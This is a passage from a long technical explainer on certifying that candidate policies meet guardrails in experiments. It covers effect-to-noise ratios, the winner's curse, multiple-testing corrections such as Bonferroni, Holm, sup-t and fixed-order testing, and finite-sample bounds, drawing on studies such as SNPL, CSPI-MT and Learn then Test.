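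*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), the working paper behind the article, uses a typical campaign to explain why. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and with a gross margin of 50% it has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25%. Average sales are $7 per person over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. That increase is 0.0047 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect per switched user in the example above. With 2 million people split evenly, the true ratio for detecting any effect would be 3.3. With 200,000 it would be 1.04, and a test at an error rate of 5% would miss the effect 74% of the time.

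Testing whether a campaign at least breaks even is closer to a strict guardrail, since the limit is a return of zero. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a return of 50% from zero, and none could reliably tell 10% from zero. To reach a true ratio of 3, the most precise experiment would have had to be 7 times larger, the median retail experiment 61 times larger and the median financial one 1,241 times larger. Lewis and Rao studied large, established firms and caution that the results may not carry over to small firms or new products, where advertising could have a bigger effect relative to sales.

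Even a large sample may not show whether a policy harms retention. Jeunen and Ustimenko tested a new recommendation policy for two weeks on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform. The policy clearly improved its target measure, by between 0.14% and 0.32%, but the interval for retention ran from −0.04% to +0.06%. The policy would have failed a strict guardrail on retention, even at an error rate of 10%, but easily passed one with a margin of 0.1%.

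### Dividing the data between building and testing

The text-message company kept only about 1% of its 1.2 million observations for testing and used most of the rest to build the candidates. Cho and colleagues describe the candidates as roughly a frontier between the two outcomes, along which the company can gain retention only by paying more. By contrast, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* used only 20% of its data to find a candidate and kept the rest for the safety test, as Cho and colleagues note in *CSPI-MT*.

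The next table shows what the text-message company could have gained by dividing its data differently. The figures are for the candidate that switches 2% of users, and they assume that errors in the estimates used to build candidates also follow the square-root law.

| Observations for testing | True ratio | Chance of passing | Increase in building errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 0.16 | 13% | – |
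| 120,000 | 0.49 | 21% | 5% |
| 600,000 | 1.10 | 43% | 41% |
| 960,000 | 1.39 | 54% | 122% |

Keeping a tenth of the data for testing would have tripled every ratio and raised the errors in building the candidates by only about 5%, so a test set of 1% is hard to justify if the aim is certification. The trade-off gets steadily worse beyond a tenth. Cho and colleagues did not measure how much worse the candidates would have become, which depends on how hard it is to learn who responds to which treatment. If responses differ only slightly between users, building may need nearly as much data as the company used, since a method that cannot tell responsive users from others produces candidates with nothing to certify.

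Collecting more data avoids the trade-off, but it takes time and money, and the population may change in the meantime. The candidate in the example needs 2.3 million test observations, almost twice the size of the whole trial.

### Adjusting for what is known beforehand

Regression adjustment lowers the noise in the outcome. An analyst predicts each user's outcome from data collected before the experiment, then subtracts that prediction, $f(X)$, from the outcome before comparing averages. CUPED, a widely used method, typically predicts a metric from the same user's earlier values, while CUPAC and MLRATE use machine-learned predictions. Jeunen shows that all three fit this formula. The doubly robust estimator also uses predictions to reduce noise when estimating the outcomes of policies that nobody ran.

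The gain depends on how well the prediction works. If it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in the outcome, the ratio grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

A prediction that explains half the variance reduces the standard error as much as doubling the test set. It would raise the ratio in the example from 0.16 to 0.23, and the chance of passing from 13% to 15%. Combined with a test set of 120,000, it would raise the ratio to 0.69 and the chance of passing to 28%. An 80% chance of passing with the original 13,000 observations would require a prediction that explains 99.4% of the variance in whether users stay, which nobody can achieve.

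Jeunen simulated a platform on which most users behave almost at random and a small group behaves more predictably. Doubly robust estimation with a model trained to be accurate where the two policies differ had 75% less variance than subtracting a constant, which doubles the ratio of the effect to its standard error. The variance was only 8% lower than with a model trained in the usual way, which raises the ratio by about 4%, so nearly all the gain came from using a model's predictions instead of a constant.

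The real gains from adjustment can be much smaller. Lewis and Rao adjusted for the data they had, which in many experiments included past sales, and the median standard error of the return on investment was still 26 percentage points. Adjustment also helps little with new users, who have no history. The prediction must use only information from before the treatment, because adjusting for something the treatment changed can remove part of the effect or create a false one.

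*SNPL* uses doubly robust estimates only in the asymptotic version of its test. The finite-sample version uses plain inverse-propensity weighting, so it doesn't get the lower standard error that outcome predictions can provide. To benefit from predictions, a company that insists on a guarantee at every sample size would need a bound that works with them.

### Choosing whom to observe

An organisation can also collect data from the users who provide the most information. In the example, only 2% of users provide any information about the candidate, and the company can compute their scores before it runs the experiment. If it enrolled 13,000 users from this group instead of from the whole population, the ratio would rise from 0.16 to 1.14 and the chance of passing from 13% to 44%. About 45,000 such users would be enough for an 80% chance. The company would still need about 2.3 million users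 to find that many, but it would only have to experiment on the 45,000.

This works less well for a long list of candidates, because each candidate switches a different group. But rules that use different cutoffs on the same score switch overlapping groups, so an observation near the cutoffs can help evaluate many of them. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) designs a single data-collection policy to evaluate many candidates. If the candidates are similar enough, it estimates each one with lower variance than running them separately with the same total number of samples. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how each policy deviates from a common reference policy, in problems where a decision also affects which situations arise later.

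Changing how traffic is split between treatments can also reduce the standard error. Jeunen simulated a comparison between a cautious policy, which nearly always chose the same action, and an exploratory one, which spread half its choices over 100 actions. Sending 81% of the traffic to the exploratory policy reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split, which raised the ratio of effect to standard error by about 10%. When the best split is unknown, he suggests starting with an even split, measuring the noise, and then adjusting. Because the adjustment depends on the noise and not on which policy is ahead, it does not give a harmful policy extra chances to pass. The method assumes that the mix of users stays the same, and the analyst has to record the probabilities used at each stage. If two treatments have equally noisy outcomes, an even split is already best.

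Adaptive designs use the results so far to decide which candidates should get more data. This can greatly reduce the data needed when some candidates are clearly bad. But a company that tests after every batch and stops at the first pass gives an unsafe policy several chances to pass by luck, so the critical value has to allow for the repeated tests.

How observations are divided among candidates also matters when the aim is to find the best one that meets a guardrail. Suppose three candidates have true ratios of 2, 1 and 0.1 with 13,000 observations each. For an 80% chance of passing, they need about 15,000, 59,000 and 5.9 million observations. A design that always sampled the candidate whose safety was least certain would use nearly all its observations on the third. The company needs only one good policy, so it is better to stop sampling candidates close to the limit unless their expected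 gain on the goal outcome is large enough to justify the extra data.

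## Why the best-looking of many candidates is often unsafe

A company that needs only one good policy might test every candidate at an error rate of 10% and adopt one that passes. Cho and colleagues call this hypothesis fishing in *CSPI-MT*. Each unsafe candidate has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, so when there are many of them, the chance of adopting an unsafe policy can be far higher than 10%.

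### How the error grows with the list

If $M$ unsafe candidates each pass with probability $p$ and their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

The table applies this formula to lists on which every candidate is equally far over the limit. (A policy exactly on the limit does not breach it, but one that is over by a hair passes just as often.)

| Candidates | On the limit | 1 standard error over | 2 standard errors over |
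|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 43% | 2.5% |
| 2,949 | 100% | 100% | 78% |

More data reduces the risk from candidates that are clearly over the limit, but not from candidates on the limit. With four times as many observations, a policy that was one standard error over is two standard errors over, and the risk from 50 such policies falls from 43% to 2.5%. Shortening the list reduces the risk from both kinds of candidate, but ten candidates on the limit still carry a 65% risk.

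Real candidates are rarely independent. Two threshold rules that use different cutoffs on the same score switch many of the same users, and the same lucky draw of users flatters both. If one rule switches $n_1$ users in the test set, and a broader rule switches those users and others, $n_2$ in total, the correlation between their estimated effects is roughly

$$\rho = \sqrt{n_1/n_2}.$$

The correlation is 0.95 for rules that switch 1,000 and 1,100 users, so testing both is hardly riskier than testing one. The correlation is only 0.5 for rules that switch 1,000 and 4,000 users.

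Testing a whole list of candidates can greatly raise the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone and the limit is strict, so every rule is exactly on the limit. The company tests every possible cutoff on one score, from a rule that switches 1% of users to one that switches everyone. As the cutoff moves, the estimate behaves like a running total, so testing every cutoff is the same problem as checking an experiment after every new user and stopping at the first pass. The chance that at least one rule passes is about 58%, however many cutoffs the company tries. Eight independent candidates would carry about the same risk. The risk is higher for lists that combine several scores, because their rules vary more.

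Correlation also tends to make passes cluster. If 40 neighbouring cutoffs all pass, that is little more evidence than a single pass, because all 40 estimates rest on nearly the same users.

### The winner's curse

Selection also makes the winner's estimate too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse. Each candidate's estimate may be right on average, but a candidate is more likely to come out on top when noise has pushed its estimate up. The bias arises even if the company never runs a test.

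For $M$ independent candidates with the same true value and the same standard error, the winner's average overstatement is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from the standard normal distribution, times the standard error. It is 0.56 standard errors for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and about 3.5 for 2,949. It never exceeds

$$SE\,\sqrt{2\ln M},$$

which grows very slowly. Cutting a list from 2,949 candidates to 50 therefore removes only about a third of the overstatement. With a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, the best of 50 useless policies seems to raise retention by 0.9 points on average. An estimate of that size would comfortably pass a test designed for one policy.

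The overstatement shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which one wins. With two candidates, it falls from 0.56 standard errors when they are equally good to 0.21 when their true values are two standard errors apart, and to 0.01 when they are four apart. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) stresses that the overstatement depends on how close the best options are to each other relative to the noise. A large sample does not prevent it if the leading candidates are close enough together, as neighbouring threshold rules usually are.

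The main example is JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135, with a standard error of $1,315.

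Andrews and colleagues simulated the original trial, assuming that the sites' true effects differed by about half as much as the estimates did. The winning site's estimate was too high in 85% or 90% of the simulations (the paper gives both figures), typically by nearly $2,000. Conventional 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But the winner's curse does not explain the failed replication. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, and the corrected forecasts still ruled out the replication's result. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original report did not publish them, but they found that the conclusion would hold even if the reconstructed values were fairly far off.

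Guardrails can suffer from the same bias. *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal rule for choosing a medical policy, which is to take the highest-value candidate among those that keep the risk of an adverse event within a limit, and to treat nobody if no candidate qualifies. This rule is correct when the true values and risks are known. But a company that applied it to raw estimates would favour candidates whose benefits were overestimated or whose risks were underestimated.

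When a company ranks equally good candidates by the goal alone and checks a guardrail only for the winner, the winner's guardrail estimate can be biased too. Measured in standard errors, that bias equals the bias in the goal estimate times the correlation between the two estimation errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the guardrail estimate is unbiased and an ordinary test at 10% is valid. In the text-message case, retention is both the goal and the guardrail, so the correlation is one and the guardrail estimate has the full bias.

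### A simulation in which every change does harm

Cho and colleagues simulated a case in which the baseline policy, treating nobody, is the best one. Each simulated person has a score between −2 and 2, and the treatment lowers the outcome by 0.25 on average at every score. The candidates are threshold rules on the score. Any candidate that treats anyone is worse than the baseline by 0.25 times the share of people it treats. The experiment treated half the people at random, and the noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 5, twenty times the size of the effect.

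Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of 20 stated error levels between 1% and 20%. Adopting the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without testing it, was wrong in more than 80% of runs. The procedures that tested the chosen cutoff on separate data all kept their error rates below the stated level.

The paper's text gives a sample size of 12,000, but the figure caption gives 2,000. With 12,000 observations, each harmful policy would be about 2.4 times as many standard errors below the baseline as with 2,000, so an error rate above 80% would be more surprising. The paper also omits the number of cutoffs, but that number need not have been large. If the treatment had no effect, at least one of ten evenly spaced cutoffs would appear beneficial 82% of the time.

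Like any error rate, the 80% doesn't measure how much harm each error does. A cutoff that treats 2% of people lowers the average outcome by only 0.005.

### All guardrails, any candidate

A company with several guardrails and many candidate policies has to run many tests. Each policy must pass all of its guardrails, but the company can adopt any policy that passes. Schultzberg and colleagues prove a result for each rule, and the two rules require opposite corrections for multiple testing.

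With a single policy picked in advance, each guardrail test can use the full error rate, because a policy that breaks guardrail $k$ satisfies

$$P(\text{passes all}) \le P(\text{passes } k) \le \alpha.$$

Additional guardrails do, however, give a safe policy more ways to fail. If a safe policy has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this when they plan the experiment. If the policy's chance of failing each of $G$ guardrails is at most $\beta/G$, its chance of failing at least one is at most

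$$G\cdot\frac{\beta}{G} = \beta.$$

To have an 80% chance of passing two guardrails, the company should therefore plan for a 90% chance of passing each. At an error rate of 10%, this takes about 1.5 times as much data as an 80% chance of passing one guardrail. An 80% chance of passing ten guardrails takes about 2.5 times as much data as for one.

The proof for "any" rules concerns success metrics, the outcomes that a change should improve. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes. If a change improves none of its $M$ success metrics and each test has an error rate of $\alpha/M$, then

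$$P(\text{at least one passes}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\alpha}{M} = \alpha.$$

The inequality holds no matter how the estimates are correlated. The chance of detecting a real improvement needs no correction, since it is at least as high as the chance of detecting one on the most promising metric alone.

The same proof works for a list of candidate policies. Let $k(\pi)$ be a guardrail that the unsafe candidate $\pi$ breaks, and suppose the company tests every guardrail of every candidate at $\alpha/M$, where $M$ is now the number of candidates. Combining the two arguments gives

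$$P(\text{some unsafe candidate passes all}) \le \sum_{\pi\ \text{unsafe}} P\big(\pi \text{ passes } k(\pi)\big) \le M\cdot\frac{\alpha}{M} = \alpha.$$

The result holds even if different candidates break different guardrails, because each candidate has its own share of the error rate.

The stricter error rate makes safe policies much less likely to pass. Suppose a candidate has a true ratio of 3 on both of two independent guardrails. Tested alone, it passes both 92% of the time. As one of 2,949 candidates, it needs an observed ratio of about 3.98 on each guardrail and passes both less than 3% of the time.

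The divisor does not include the number of guardrails. *SNPL*, however, uses lower confidence bounds that hold jointly for every guardrail of every policy it tests. Cho and colleagues prove that these bounds are valid, but the joint guarantee is stricter than the decision to adopt a policy requires. It fails if any one bound is above the true gap, even if the policy is well inside the limit or cannot be adopted because it has already failed another guardrail.

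This extra protection requires little additional data when there are few guardrails. If a company tested all 2,949 policies on two guardrails and divided the error rate by the number of policy-guardrail pairs, the critical value would rise from 3.98 to 4.15. A policy would then need about 7% more data for the same chance of passing a given guardrail. With ten guardrails, it would need about 23% more. The company could then see how far inside each limit a policy is, for every policy at once. It may want this if it has to report the size of an effect as well as its direction.

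### What inference on winners corrects

Andrews and colleagues instead take the choice of the winner as given and infer its true effect from the data. Suppose the candidates' estimates are independent. The winner's estimate must be above the runner-up's, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The lower confidence bound at an error rate of 10% is the true effect at which a winning estimate would be at least as high as the observed one exactly 10% of the time.

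The corrected bound depends heavily on the winner's lead over the runner-up. Suppose the winner's observed ratio is 2. An ordinary lower bound would be 0.72 standard errors above the limit. If the runner-up's ratio is 0, the corrected bound is 0.52, and the winner still passes. If the runner-up's ratio is 1, the bound is −0.42, and if it is 1.8, the bound is −9.5. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a rule for independent estimates, under which the winner passes only if its p-value is less than $\alpha$ times the next smallest. The p-value is the chance that a policy exactly on the limit would look at least this good. At an error rate of 10%, the winner's p-value must be less than a tenth of the runner-up's.

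Near-ties do less damage when the candidates are similar. The general formula of Andrews and colleagues implies that, when the standard errors are equal, the effective lead is the observed lead divided by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A lead of 0.2 over a candidate with a correlation of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a lead of 2 over an independent one. This means a list of threshold rules can have a usable winner even when neighbouring rules have almost the same estimates.

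These bounds are conditional, meaning their stated error rate holds separately for each candidate that might win. For most purposes, Andrews and colleagues recommend a weaker, unconditional guarantee, which only has to hold on average over all possible winners. Their hybrid method first uses a tenth of the error rate to build an interval that is valid for all candidates at once, then applies the conditional method within it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the conditional intervals can become infinitely long when the best options are close, and that the hybrid method prevents this.

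The intervals differed greatly in width when Andrews and colleagues selected neighbourhoods with high estimated economic mobility in 50 American commuting zones. Ordinary intervals for the benefit of the selected neighbourhoods averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, hybrid intervals 3.58 and conditional intervals 21.46. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects that the hybrid method never quite returns to an ordinary interval when there is an obvious winner, because it has already used part of its error rate. In JOBSTART, which had an obvious winner, the hybrid interval was within about 4% of the ordinary length.

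A valid lower bound for the winner also works as a safety test. If the company adopts the winner only when the bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps the baseline, it makes a false certification only when the bound is higher than the true gap, which happens at most 10% of the time. With several guardrails, the errors can add up under the unconditional guarantee, because different winners may break different guardrails. The conditional guarantee treats the winner as fixed, which also fixes the guardrail it breaks, so the argument for "all" rules applies and each guardrail can be tested at the full 10% error rate.

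But the guarantee covers only the candidate that won under the original rule. If the winner fails and the company moves on to the runner-up, it has changed the rule. Andrews and colleagues warn that changing the choice in response to corrected results requires further corrections, and they do not intend their method as a guide to choosing. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) studies the selection of several options at once, such as all those with statistically significant effects, which requires correcting for both selection and multiple testing.

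The main results in *Inference on Winners* also don't cover choices made under guardrails. The paper gives the example of picking the site with the largest gain in earnings among those with no estimated fall in school completion. Theory in its appendix could handle such cases, but someone would have to work out the details for each one. The text-message company could avoid this difficulty by testing only the candidate with the highest estimated retention. But delivery cost rises with retention along the company's frontier, so that candidate is likely to be among the most expensive and may well exceed the cost limit.

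## How wide the safety bound must be for many candidates

The critical value of 1.28 suits a single policy and a sample large enough for its estimate to follow the normal distribution. A company with a small sample or many candidates has to subtract more from the estimate. Part of the increase makes the guarantee hold at every sample size, and the rest accounts for the number of candidates.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

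Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound of this kind. It needs only the range $R$, the distance between the largest and smallest amounts that one observation can contribute to the estimated gap. If $M$ policies and $|S|$ guardrails share the error rate $\alpha$, the bound subtracts

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M|S|/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

from every estimate, however noisy or quiet the outcome is.

The finite-sample version of *SNPL* uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which also takes the measured noise into account:

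$$\hat L = \hat G - \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\frac{3M|S|}{2\alpha}}{n}} - \frac{3R\,\ln\frac{3M|S|}{2\alpha}}{n}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of one observation's contribution. The first deduction is a multiple of the standard error, with the multiplier acting as a critical value. The second, the range term, protects against rare large values that the sample may have missed and does not depend on the variance.

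For retention in the text-message case, a user whom the candidate and the baseline treat differently contributes between −2 and 2, so $R$ is 4. With 2,949 policies, two guardrails and an error rate of 0.1, the logarithm is 11.4 and the range term is 3 × 4 × 11.4 / 13,000, or about 0.0105. A policy that raised retention by one percentage point across the whole population would therefore fail even if the data contained no noise. Cutting the list to ten policies halves the range term to 0.0053.

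The table compares the deductions for two policies, in percentage points of retention. It assumes that half of users stay, that the company uses plain inverse-propensity weighting, and that all 2,949 policies and both guardrails share the error rate.

| Bound | Policy that switches 2% of users | Policy that switches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.9 | 7.0 |
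| Normal | 0.7 | 5.1 |

For the policy that switches everyone, the empirical Bernstein bound is about a third wider than the normal one. For the narrow policy it is 2.6 times as wide, because the range term does not shrink when fewer users contribute noise. The range term falls in inverse proportion to the number of observations, so it eventually becomes negligible, but for the earlier candidate with a true gain of 0.0002, it would exceed the gain until the test set reached about 680,000 observations.

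When the guardrail is a plain count of errors, an exact binomial bound is usually better. It takes as its upper limit the error rate at which so few errors would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$. After zero errors in $n$ cases, this limit is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

In a skin-cancer imaging example from *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), a policy made no serious errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma. Because the list of candidates was long, each bound was allowed only a small probability of failing. At that level, the exact binomial upper limit on the serious-error rate was 21.6%, compared with 34.8% for Hoeffding and 62.0% for a version of empirical Bernstein. The measured variance was zero, so the empirical Bernstein limit comes entirely from its range term.

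Many losses are graded rather than yes or no, such as the share of an image's assigned labels that are wrong. For losses between 0 and 1, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) computes one p-value from a Hoeffding-type inequality and another by multiplying a binomial probability by $e$, about 2.7, and uses the smaller. It drops the factor of $e$ when the loss is yes or no. For losses without an upper limit, it uses the normal approximation instead.

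Betting-based bounds avoid a separate range term. Imagine someone who starts with one dollar and bets, user by user, that the policy is safe. Before each observation they choose a stake $\lambda$, and the observation's contribution $D$ to the gap then multiplies their money by $1+\lambda D$. If the true gap is zero or negative, their expected wealth never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. A single policy passes when the bettor reaches 10 dollars, and each of 2,949 policies passes at 29,490 dollars. With well-chosen stakes, this takes an observed ratio of roughly

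$$\sqrt{2\ln(M/\alpha)},$$

which is 2.1 for one policy and 4.5 for 2,949. The corresponding normal critical values are 1.28 and 3.98, so the relative price of a guarantee at every sample size falls as the list grows.

The older bounds detect far fewer improvements in practice. In the simulations of *CSPI-MT*, a test based on a concentration inequality never found an improvement, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline. In the text-message data, with normal bounds and 1,000 observations, the best of the standard procedures that Cho and colleagues tried returned a new policy in about 60% of runs. With finite-sample bounds, the best returned one in 34% of runs, even with 12,000 observations. The finite-sample version also used a less precise estimator, which explains some of this difference.

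### When the normal approximation fails

Bounds based on a normal approximation can be badly wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a policy is allowed to make errors in at most 5% of cases, and its true error rate is slightly higher. In a test of 42 cases, it has about a 12% chance of making no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the policy passes whatever the critical value is. Correcting for multiple candidates doesn't help, because the correction only raises the critical value.

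The normal approximation also gets worse further out in the tail of the distribution, and a long list of candidates requires the company to use bounds there. For example, suppose a policy is exactly on a limit of 1% and is tested on 1,000 cases, with an estimated standard error. At a stated error rate of 10%, a normal bound passes it 12.9% of the time, which is tolerable. If the policy is one of 2,949, it should pass only 0.0034% of the time. The normal bound passes it whenever it makes three errors or fewer, which happens 1.0% of the time, about 300 times too often. The exact binomial test could not certify the policy with 1,000 cases, because certification at this level requires about 1,025 cases without an error.

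Heavy tails cause the same problem for averages of money or time. Suppose a policy saves one cent on nearly every user but loses $500 on one user in 20,000. It loses 1.5 cents per user on average. A sample of 13,000 users under this policy has a 52% chance of containing no large loss, in which case the policy looks like a small, certain gain. A bound based on the range would avoid this error, but it would be so wide that hardly any policy could pass. Capping the outcome at a fixed amount makes the bound narrower, but the certificate then covers only the capped outcome.

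Retention is a milder case because no user can contribute more than 2 in either direction, and positive and negative errors largely mirror each other. A normal bound on 13,000 observations is therefore probably adequate for all but the narrowest policies. Small samples are still a risk. Among the text-message runs with 500 observations or fewer, Cho and colleagues report an error rate of up to 44% for a procedure that used three quarters of the data to choose a policy and left at most 125 observations for the normal test. The 44% is again a share of the runs that returned a new policy, so the share among all runs may have stayed within 10%.

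### Four corrections on one example

Suppose the company has four threshold rules, A to D, on the same score. Each treats more users than the one before, which raises both retention and delivery cost. Delivery cost is the guardrail, and the observed ratios are 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4. The estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, and the overall error rate is 10%. Every policy would pass if the company had picked it in advance and tested it alone. The table gives each policy's critical value under four corrections.

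| Policy | Observed ratio | Bonferroni | Holm | Sup-t | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 1.96, passes | 1.96, passes | 1.57, passes | 1.28, passes |
| B | 1.9 | 1.96, fails | 1.83, passes | 1.57, passes | 1.28, passes |
| C | 1.6 | 1.96, fails | 1.64, fails | 1.57, passes | 1.28, passes |
| D | 1.4 | 1.96, fails | Not tested | 1.57, fails | 1.28, passes |

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates, which here gives each policy 2.5%. When candidates are similar, this is stricter than necessary. If all four policies were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass only about 4.7% of the time, less than half the 10% the company allowed.

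Holm's procedure tests the policies in order from the highest ratio to the lowest, at levels $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/3$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, and stops at the first failure. To see why this is valid, suppose $k$ of the policies are unsafe. When the procedure reaches the first unsafe one, at least $k$ policies remain, so the level is at most $\alpha/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ unsafe policies passes at that level is at most $\alpha$. Holm certifies every policy that Bonferroni certifies and sometimes more, as it does with B. But its first step is identical to Bonferroni's, so it certifies none when Bonferroni certifies none. A company that needs only one policy therefore gains a wider choice among those that pass, but no increase in the detection rate.

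The sup-t bound accounts for correlations between the candidates' errors. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho and colleagues estimate these correlations and use them to simulate 10,000 sets of errors. They record the largest error in each set, measured in standard errors, and use the 90th percentile of these maximums as the critical value for every policy. For four candidates, the critical value is 1.94 if the errors are independent, which is only slightly below Bonferroni's, and 1.57 if they have a correlation of 0.9.

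For long lists, sup-t can give a much smaller critical value than Bonferroni. If the candidates are all the cutoffs on one score, from a rule that switches 1% of users to one that switches everyone, the sup-t critical value is about 2.5 however finely the company spaces them. With 2,949 cutoffs, Bonferroni would require 3.98, and a policy would need about twice as much data to have the same chance of passing. Lists that combine several scores fall in between. But sup-t relies on the normal approximation, so it has the same problems with rare events and heavy tails.

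Testing in a fixed order lets the company test each policy at the full 10% error rate. The company lists the candidates before seeing the test data, starts with the first, and moves to the next only if the current one passes. Because the order is set in advance, the test data don't affect which unsafe policy comes first on the list. A false certification can happen only if that policy passes, which has a probability of at most 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this method certified far more than Bonferroni in their experiments. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the method as requiring an order chosen in advance.

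Fixed-order testing works best when the company already knows which candidates are safest. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 images to choose among about a million pairs of thresholds for an image classifier. One threshold rejected unfamiliar images and the other decided how many labels to return. Since moving either threshold changed the risks in a known direction, they could start with the cautious pairs and pass the allowed error rate on to neighbouring pairs. The selected pair broke a limit in 10% of repetitions, exactly the rate they had allowed.

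The weakness is that the procedure certifies nothing if the first policy fails. If A's ratio had been 1.2, the procedure would have stopped there, however strong B, C and D were. Policies far down the list are also harder to certify. If ten independent policies each have a 90% chance of passing, the procedure certifies the tenth only 35% of the time. One remedy in *Learn then Test* is to start at several points on the list and divide the error rate among them. Starting at both A and C would raise the critical value to 1.64 and certify A and B.

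Another remedy is to learn the order from separate data. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, did this for 6,480 configurations of a language model that classifies text, which skipped different parts of the computation. They aimed to minimise computation without losing more than a stated amount of accuracy. Using one part of the data, they kept only the configurations on the Pareto frontier, those that no other configuration beat on every outcome, and ordered them from most to least likely to pass. They then tested these configurations in that order on the other part.

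Across five classification tasks, this method chose configurations that needed the least computation among the valid methods compared. One alternative ordered all 6,480 configurations by their chance of passing. It used slightly more of the permitted accuracy loss, but its chosen configurations needed more computation because it had no way to choose between configurations that were about equally accurate. Picking a configuration without correction broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the same method to locating sounds. The method's benefit depends on how well the first part of the data predicts the second. When effect-to-noise ratios are low, the order is mostly noise, and an unlucky first policy ends the search.

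### What a shorter list saves

The next table shows the effect of the Bonferroni correction at an overall error rate of 10%, using normal bounds. The third column gives the number of observations needed for an 80% chance of passing, relative to the number needed with a single candidate.

| Candidates | True ratio needed for an 80% chance | Observations needed | Chance of passing at a true ratio of 3 |
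|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 times | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 3.4 times | 46% |
| 2,949 | 4.8 | 5.2 times | 16% |

The first few candidates increase the data needed the most. Going from one candidate to ten more than doubles it, while going from 2,949 to a million would raise it only from 5.2 to about 8 times what one candidate requires. The text-message company could therefore reduce the data it needs by at most a factor of about five by shortening its list, and only if it kept a single candidate. Moving a tenth of the trial into the test set would give it nine times as many test observations, which would help more than cutting the list from 2,949 to one.

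Shortening the list of candidates helps most when a policy's true ratio is between about 2 and 5. At a ratio of 3, cutting the list from 2,949 candidates to one raises the chance of passing from 16% to 96%. A policy with a true ratio of 0.008 would need about 4.7 billion observations on the full list and about 900 million on its own, and no company could collect either number.

In the simulations in *SNPL*, the number of candidates has a similarly modest effect. With the Bonferroni correction, Cho and colleagues found a new policy in 54% of runs with 2,500 candidates, 54% with 1,000 and 63% with 500. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Cutting the list from 2,500 to 500 lowers the critical value by about 0.4 standard errors, which should increase the success rate only slightly.

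### Shortening the list in advance

A company can shorten its list in any way it likes, as long as the outcomes in the test set play no part. It can drop candidates that broke a guardrail on the data used to build them. Those estimates are biased, but the bias affects only which policies survive, and the test set still judges the survivors fairly. The company must then test with the shorter list and leave it alone. If it adds candidates after seeing that the first batch failed, the original correction no longer covers them. (A shortlist drawn from the test data itself needs a different kind of correction.)

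A method can also set aside a separate sample for shortlisting candidates. The shortlisting method in *CSPI-MT* uses 20% of the data and begins with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass. It then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains, starting with those most correlated with the first. It adds a cutoff only if every policy on the shortlist would still have a lower bound above zero after the critical value rises. Adding highly correlated cutoffs barely raises the sup-t critical value, so the shortlist can include several without making the safety bounds much wider.

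Merging near-duplicates loses very little, because their estimates are highly correlated. If a company spaced its cutoffs so that each rule switched 10% more users than the last, about 50 rules would cover the range from 1% of users to everyone. With Bonferroni, certifying 50 candidates takes about 40% less data than certifying 2,949. With sup-t, merging saves almost no data, because the simulated critical value already reflects the overlap.

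Harsher cuts risk dropping the best safe policy. Cutting the 2,949 candidates to 100 lowers the ratio that a policy needs by about 0.9 standard errors, and cutting them to ten lowers it by about 1.7. If the best true ratio on a shortlist of ten is more than 1.7 below the best on the full list, the company would have done better to test all the candidates. Even if the shortlist keeps an equally safe policy, it may leave out the one with the largest gain on the goal outcome, and the company cannot tell this from a certificate.

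### Harm tests for medical images

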